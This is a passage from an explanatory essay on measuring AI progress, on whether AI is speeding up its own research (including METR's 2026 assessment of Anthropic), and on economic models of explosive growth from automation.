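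If someone uses the chart to predict when AI will replace people at some job, the choice of success rate can therefore affect the predicted date more than the choice of curve. A factor of 11 is about three and a half doublings, which take more than a year at the recent pace.

### One history on several scales

Even with perfect measurements, the shape of a growth curve depends on the unit. A chess program's progress can be linear in Elo points, exponential in its odds against a fixed opponent and S-shaped in its expected score, and none of these is the true shape. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten, so a program that gains a steady 50 points a year doubles its odds every 2.4 years. After 20 years it has gained 1,000 points, and its odds have risen from even to 316 to 1. Its expected score against the same opponent follows the upper half of an S-curve, rising from 50 percent to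 76 percent after four years, 91 percent after eight and 99.7 percent after twenty.

Equal steps in task length aren't equally hard either, although task length looks like a more natural unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

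The best models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4 and o1, so steady progress could have looked like a burst of acceleration. In that case, growth should have slowed once horizons passed half an hour. But by Greenblatt's figures, the doubling time fell further in 2025, which suggests that the acceleration was at least partly real.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a second view of the same years. Epoch AI computes it from many benchmarks with a logistic model, in which the gap between a system's score and the difficulty of a benchmark sets the odds of success, much as a gap in Elo ratings does. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year, and a later estimate of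 14 points a year since September 2024 shows no further change. Like Nordhaus's computing record, the chart looks like two straight lines that meet at an angle. Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to a METR investigation described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A straight line on the ECI, like one in Elo, is not evidence that progress is linear. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to the pace that METR reports. The steady ECI line and the steep METR chart are therefore compatible. Both fit exponential growth in task length since 2024, with no clear sign that the growth rate keeps rising. Their agreement is weaker confirmation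 than it seems, because both rely largely on tasks that a computer can score.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Automatic scoring is one of several ways in which METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a model rarely has to deal with other agents, use a limited resource carefully or live with the consequences of a mistake, and METR's researchers acknowledge these differences themselves. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. His conclusion that the benchmark has almost no bearing on economic change seems too strong, since a system that completes 12-hour programming tasks half the time is more useful than one that does so only for four-minute tasks. But his objections do apply to anyone who reads the vertical axis as a measure of jobs.

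Naam tries to estimate the difference with figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published their models' success rates on their own researchers' tasks, which vary in length. By his calculation, the models are 80 percent reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure somewhat to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Task lengths converted from the ECI are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

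Much of this gap may come from how people estimate the time a task would take a human. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Researchers may also give harder problems to better models, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length.

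A constant gap wouldn't change the shape of the curve. Even a hundredfold difference is fewer than seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, ordinary work would trail the benchmark by about two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the length of tasks AI can complete could grow exponentially on the benchmark but much more slowly in the work people want done. Four months of data from one company can't establish this, but further releases of the same figures could.

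## AI systems that speed up AI research

Many tasks like those METR times are everyday work at an AI company, so a model that can complete longer ones may help build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude can work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is still much worse at choosing goals. Recursive self-improvement includes partial help like this as well as full automation. Good assumed in 1965 that such help would set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not ask how much each improvement contributes to the next. An equation from growth economics reduces that question to two numbers.

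### The research feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones, who later helped to measure the growing research effort behind Moore's law, published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

As Ord explains, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ measures crowding, which occurs because researchers duplicate each other's work and lose time coordinating. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41 percent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.6, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 34 percent if the number of researchers stays the same.

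With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it had allowed the population to grow exponentially, which kept adding researchers.

AI could supply those researchers without any growth in population. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A measure their efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides. If C is the total computing power, then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

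dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each gain in efficiency makes the next one harder to find, but it also adds labour to find it. Growth is hyperbolic if the second effect is larger, that is, if λ > β.

The table compares two values of λ, with β at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes one year.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent r | 1.2 | 0.9 |
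| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |
| Singularity | after 7.7 years | none |

Exponential growth would take ten years to produce the same thousandfold gain. Whether growth in the model explodes therefore depends on a modest difference in λ, which nobody observes directly.

Growth can become much faster even when r is below 1, because the loop amplifies growth that comes from outside it. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.6, and computing power grows by 10 percent a year. The extra computing power raises the growth rate of efficiency, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. The two effects balance when efficiency grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as computing power, which here is five times as fast, or 50 percent a year. Progress would then be rapid and exponential, but only for as long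 as companies kept adding computing power.

Ord credits a recent version of this model to Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), who consider AI that does research as well as a person does. Their model avoids the problem of how to measure intelligence because A stands for computational efficiency. Ord points out that the supply of labour explodes in this model, while the ability of each researcher stays the same. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but adds that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

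The simple equation also assumes that people do none of the research. If they supply a fixed amount of labour H, then L = H + CA, and doubling the efficiency of AI no longer doubles the labour. When AI supplies a share s of the total, the exponent at that moment is

r = 1 + λs − β

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r exceeds 1 only when AI does more than three quarters of the research. Below that share, any acceleration has to come from outside the loop, such as from spending on chips. This calculation assumes that AI can replace people at any research task. If people remain necessary for some tasks, the loop is even weaker.

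The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback loop could stay strong for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that some research steps may not speed up with the rest, and that physical resources set limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvements in performance.

Thorstad uses chip research as an example of ideas getting harder to find, but it also shows the limits of that argument. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of about 0.8 for chip density corresponds to a β of about 0.2. But if AI did the work and its labour grew in proportion to chip density, r would be 1.8. The growing difficulty of finding ideas prevents an explosion only if β exceeds λ, and for chips that would require so much crowding that λ fell below about 0.2. Thorstad's point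 about steps that don't speed up is harder to answer, because Jones's equation has no term for them.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

A better AI system can contribute to further research only after it is built, which takes time. Ord calls the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes its generation time. In his examples, a cycle could take decades if it requires a successor to today's chip-printing machines, and months if it requires better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Redesigning the scaffold, the software around a model, might take seconds. But such quick loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the rest improves as well.

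The continuous equation ignores these delays, which changes the result. Take r = 2, with A starting at 1 and initially growing at 100 percent a year. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

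Ord proves a general result for growth that comes in rounds. If the nth round takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n, there is a singularity if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to two years, and A reaches infinity in that time even if each round adds only the same small amount.

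The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this second type in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI takes over the research behind the doublings. Once speed has doubled, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The steps of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on add up to four years, so speed would become infinite after four years.

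The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that the steps can shrink more slowly than by half each time and still lead to a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the steps add up to about 3.3 years, but if it is only n times as fast, their total grows without limit. Ideas getting harder to find can delay the singularity without preventing it. With the exponent of 1.8 from the chip example, each step takes 57 percent as long as the one before, and the singularity comes after 4.7 years instead of four.

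A minimum generation time does prevent it. Designing, manufacturing and installing a new chip takes some time however fast the designers think. The table shows Solomonoff's example with and without a floor of three months.

| Speed compared with the start | Years elapsed, no floor | Years elapsed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
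| 512 | 3.992 | 5 |
| 8,192 | 3.9995 | 6 |
| infinite | 4 | never |

With the floor, growth is superexponential for three and a half years and then exponential, with four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. Computing power that grew this fast would transform the world as surely as a singularity would, at least until it hit some other limit. Ord's theorem is therefore a strong argument against taking the infinity literally, but a much weaker one against expecting a takeoff.

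He thinks an explosion would probably pass through similar phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can fall no further, growth settles at a faster exponential rate, and progress finally levels off at some ceiling. This ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence, for example because current neural networks or the available training data limit how capable a system can become.

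The usual charts report doubling times, which can't substitute for generation times. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and successive models are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as good as their predecessors. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and would approach zero if the pattern continued. The generation time is still a year, so there is no singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

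### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most of the data needed to test these models is secret. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of it, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

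The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), quotes METR's summary of the data it received. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code, and figures for training compute and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

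METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

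The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of doubt, because the result also depends on how METR analyses the scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |

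A figure of 1.1 times would mean almost no acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Without such models, thezvi writes, someone could still argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Outsiders can't test these models, so they have to accept the scores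 that rule out this argument without checking them.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and not to messier work. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

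Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, the company would progress at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

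AI's share was probably smaller at first. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in Mythos Preview's scores, quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people behind the advances to confirm that AI had not helped them significantly. So at least one of the jumps that make the recent curve steep seems to have come from human ideas.

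Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are far higher than METR's. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, the average for Mythos 5 was about six times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

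Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. On a straightforward reading, this means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

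*My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. Larger training runs and more data supply the rest. If algorithms account for 70 percent and the rest doesn't speed up, algorithmic research must go 2.4 times as fast to double overall progress.

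Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code written to estimate how much coding agents help researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He published this in July as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed. The assumption about the value of a line is the weak point, since AI may well write longer code, or code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

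The staff polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right if research is very crowded. In Jones's equation, twelve times as much labour doubles the pace of progress when λ is about 0.28. But a λ that low would weaken the feedback. With β at 0.6, r would be only 0.68 even if AI did all the research. The comparison is loose, because making one researcher faster is different from hiring eleven more. The polls may also be wrong. Still, a large gap between personal productivity and company-wide progress is a reason to doubt that the feedback loop will run away.

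Anthropic's staff told METR that AI systems still contribute mostly by assisting human researchers, though METR also saw some signs that the systems would soon contribute more on their own. If AI's share of the labour rises, the exponent r also rises. METR found no strong diminishing returns so far and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times with new information.

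### The missing evidence

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The full version ran to about 100 pages. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material. It also reports that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

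Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks".

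Both reasons for secrecy are plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it would for an ordinary scientific result. METR has some independence, since it is funded by donations and reached its own conclusions. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a motive to look fast to investors and safe to regulators, so it isn't obvious which way its interests would push the figures.

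Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. Its public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had still not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

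According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

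### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's findings led many people to expect automated AI research sooner. thezvi says he changed his view only a little, because the AI companies had been describing the same trend. He puts progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027* and says a naive extrapolation suggests fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

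Cotra, who had already found her time-horizon forecasts too conservative, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had passed the threshold the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Todd, whose chart of task lengths Naam discusses, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

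Todd's extrapolation shares a weakness with other forecasts of full automation. AI's share of research work can rise quickly while AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, then rise more slowly when the remaining tasks need judgment. The November results from METR's new evaluation tasks suggest that some tasks do need such judgment, because models did badly at designing useful tests. Naam's figures point to the same problem at OpenAI, where performance on real research tasks improved more slowly than expected from benchmark trends. These figures don't directly contradict METR's estimate, because that estimate covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic.

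### A doubled rate and a rising rate

If METR is right, Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. That would be a large change, but hyperbolic growth requires the rate to keep rising. METR's figure compares only two averages, so it can't show whether the rate does.

Very different histories could produce the same pair of averages. One company's rate of progress might have jumped to 1.9 times the old level in October 2025 and stayed there. Another's might have climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old level over the following year, which also averages 1.9. If each pattern continued for a second year, the first company would average 1.9 again and the second 3.7. Even the second pattern would not lead to a singularity. On an index like AECI, where a steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in task length, a steadily climbing rate means that task length grows superexponentially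 but remains finite at every date, as in Ord's example of monthly gains of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

METR's view that AI's contribution grew over the year doesn't necessarily favour the climbing pattern, because the human advances of late 2025 contributed most at the start. The total could have been nearly flat while AI replaced those advances as the main cause.

Jones's equation also allows for an acceleration that fades. With λ at 0.5, a one-time fourfold increase in research labour doubles the growth rate. If labour then stops growing and β is 0.6, the growth rate returns to its old level once efficiency has risen by a factor of 3.2. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. If that growth rate doubled, it would return to its old level in about nine months under these assumptions. METR did not find strong diminishing returns,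 which is evidence against so quick a fade, but Anthropic kept the evidence behind that finding confidential.

To distinguish these cases, an outside assessor would need to know the rate of progress over several successive periods and the share of the work that AI did in each. Generation times, meaning how long it takes for one model to help build the next, would be even more useful. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about three months of one another, but the gaps between those dates don't show generation times because companies can train several models in parallel.

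## From AI capability to economic growth

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The economist Charles Jones uses this comparison in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) to explain why better machines need not make the economy grow much faster. Likewise, even if AI models keep improving at twice their earlier pace, as METR thinks Anthropic's do, economic growth may not speed up much.

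Economists commonly call growth explosive when gross world product rises by 30 percent a year or more. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this threshold. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson notes in a summary of the report that it would double every two to three years at 30 percent. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts only growth beyond the previous peak, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster. Steady growth of 30 percent a year would be explosive in this sense but not superexponential.

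### Workers that output can buy

Kremer's loop from output to people to ideas broke when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, which Davidson dates to about 1880. Extra output still paid for more machines, but each additional machine adds less to output when the number of workers stays the same. Once every employee has a good laptop, for example, another thousand laptops add almost nothing to output.

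AI could restore the feedback loop between output and research. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can, for less money. Businesses could then use their output to buy workers as easily as they buy laptops, and some of those workers would do research. Doubling the number of factories and workers would double output with existing technology, and better technology would raise it further.

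Erdil and Besiroglu put this into an equation. If AI can do all the work, output Y depends on technology A and on a stock of machines K that includes the AI workers:

Y = AK^a

When a is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. If production also needs something that money can't buy more of, such as land, a is smaller. Technology improves as in Jones's research equation, where λ measures crowding and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth is then hyperbolic if

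a + λ/β > 1

The study by Bloom and colleagues that also measured chip research implies a λ/β of about 0.32 for the whole US economy. The exponent a therefore only has to exceed 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that existing estimates of a are well above that.

Hyperbolic growth isn't necessarily fast, though. With a and λ both at 1, these equations give a growth exponent r of about 1.24. An economy growing 3 percent a year at the start of this path would need more than 120 years to reach 30 percent. An explosion this century therefore requires growth to jump soon after AI workers become available, and the size of the jump depends on the workers' cost.

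To estimate it, Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that technology stands still and the economy simply keeps buying machines and AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does the work of one average person, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, c was about 15,000 dollars at 2023 chip prices. The economy would have to invest 20 percent of its output, which is ordinary for Western countries. If it takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, c is 150,000 dollars, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces.

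If chips got cheaper at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu assume, this tenfold gap would close in about eight years. But their calculation leaves out the robots that many jobs would need and any rise in chip prices caused by demand for AI workers. They also estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million such workers, compared with a US labour force of 165 million.

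People also have to want the extra output. When the human population doubles, so does the number of customers for houses and meals, but AI workers would produce for the same number of people as before. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth much harder if AI could not speed up research and invent new things to buy. But they argue that, with existing technology, raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over.

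### The return that savers require

A savings rate of 20 percent is ordinary today, but people who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save this year. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, built this reluctance into a simple model of the supply of capital:

r = p + ag

In this equation, r is the yearly return that investors require, not the growth exponent, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Impatience, p, is about 3 percent a year. The number a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and Hanson sets it at 1. If consumption grows 2 percent a year, investors require a 5 percent return, and if it grows 30 percent, they require 33 percent.

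Explosive growth requires a high return even on the least profitable project that investors fund, because they keep adding projects until the next one no longer pays enough. A technology that makes a few projects hugely profitable may therefore do little for growth. Companies race to exploit those projects first, and by starting earlier and spending more they use up most of the extra profit. Hanson concludes that a technology could cause explosive growth only if it improved almost every form of capital at once.

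Few technologies are that general. Hanson argued that even free electricity would make only a small difference in the short term, because customers pay mostly for delivery. He thought any single technology was unlikely to push the economy into fast growth, but all new technologies together might do so in about a century and a half.

AI that could replace people in nearly every job comes close to meeting Hanson's condition, but AI that only writes software does not. Hanson later modelled the more general kind, and Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in his 2001 model rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which he put at 40 percent.

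### The slowest tasks set the pace

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) argues that economic growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The argument builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes much more productive than the rest, as farming did, its products get cheap and its share of the economy usually shrinks. The industries that improve slowly then make up more of the economy, so they limit overall growth more.

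How much scarce tasks limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks produces only finite output.

Suppose a workshop handles one order at a time, and each order passes through ten departments that take a week each. Machines then make the work in nine of the departments instantaneous. An order now takes one week instead of ten, so the workshop is only ten times as fast, and better machines in those nine departments can't speed it up any further.

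This example corresponds to a σ of 1/2. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula for the gain when tasks that account for a share s of total costs become infinitely productive:

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at 0.9 and σ at 1/2, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold gain, while Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold gain from the same numbers. The results differ because the formula leaves the remaining department as it was, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu move the staff of the nine automated departments into it. If that department's work divides perfectly, an order then takes a tenth of a week.

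| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, since a laid-off programmer can't immediately become a nurse or an electrician. The left-hand column is too pessimistic for periods longer than a few years. But σ matters even more than retraining, and the two papers use different values for it. Erdil and Besiroglu treat 0.45 to 0.87 as plausible, based on studies of how easily US firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. In their model, substitution between tasks differs from substitution between capital and labour, because a firm can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks, so the studies of US firms don't establish the value of σ.

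When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is low, even huge productivity gains from automation raise output little if they cover only part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise US output by about 2 percent at a σ of 1/2, because software makes up 2 percent of the economy. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3.

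Automation can also continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. In one case that Aghion and colleagues work out, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, but the economy settles into steady exponential growth, and workers as a group still earn about two thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on goods that aren't automated. This would explain how a century of automation could leave the growth rate of rich countries almost unchanged.

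Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research as well and simulate the future under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of automation in US business since 1950, growth accelerates, but only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than without any acceleration. If AI makes the whole economy automate the way the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks.

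The historical data behind these simulations is weak. Nobody has measured which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

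It is also impossible to tell from past growth whether machines will eventually do every task. In the first simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks are never automated or all tasks eventually are. After that, growth becomes very slow if people still do the 3 percent and explodes if machines do everything.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to these weak links. Some of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios at 13 percent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent by then because it expects automation to come sooner than the economists assume. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate, but only after AI has automated the vast majority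 of the weak links.

### Land, law and the pace of automation

Growth also needs land and energy, but current use of both is far below the limits. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and other built-up areas cover less than 2 percent of its habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold even if land use becomes no more efficient. At 30 percent a year, output would grow that much in less than 18 years, so these limits could make explosive growth brief, though they don't rule it out.

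Erdil and Besiroglu think government bans on automation are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They point out that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers still moved machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s. This precedent shows how hard it is to keep a technology inside one country. But a government can enforce a rule at home that a doctor or judge must approve every AI decision, which makes the approval a bottleneck.

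People may also keep doing some tasks because AI remains unreliable. If people still do a quarter of all tasks for either reason and σ is one third, automating the rest raises output only eightfold, even if all workers can move freely to the remaining tasks. Over 30 years, that is growth of about 7 percent a year.

Slow automation would also hold down annual growth. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years would transform the world, but it amounts to growth of only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that full automation would take that long, and think 30 to 40 years is about the longest it could plausibly take. They add that when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating one percent of them each year has little effect on growth at first and an enormous effect at the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear.

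Davidson also answers the objection that no economy has ever grown at 30 percent a year. World growth of 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and of 3 percent shortly after 1900 were also unprecedented, and China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018. These examples show that growth can exceed past records, but they give little support for 30 percent in particular, especially since China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

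Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He reached this figure by combining a more than 30 percent chance that developers build sufficiently advanced AI in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Without such AI, he expects economic growth to slow as population growth slows. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. The economists in the best survey Davidson could find were far more sceptical, and all were at least 90 percent confident that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only from the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

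### Signs in the economy so far

Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing speeds, also tested whether the economy shows signs of an approaching singularity. Davidson reports that these tests, published in 2021, found none. He takes this as a reason to doubt that growth will explode within about twenty years, but not as strong evidence about later decades. He adds that the rapid growth of machine learning could be an early sign that is still too small to affect national statistics.

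One possible sign of a takeoff is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which should rise towards 100 percent as machines take over the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US business, this share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. The increase since 2000 is in the predicted direction, but nearly all of it came before firms began to use large language models.

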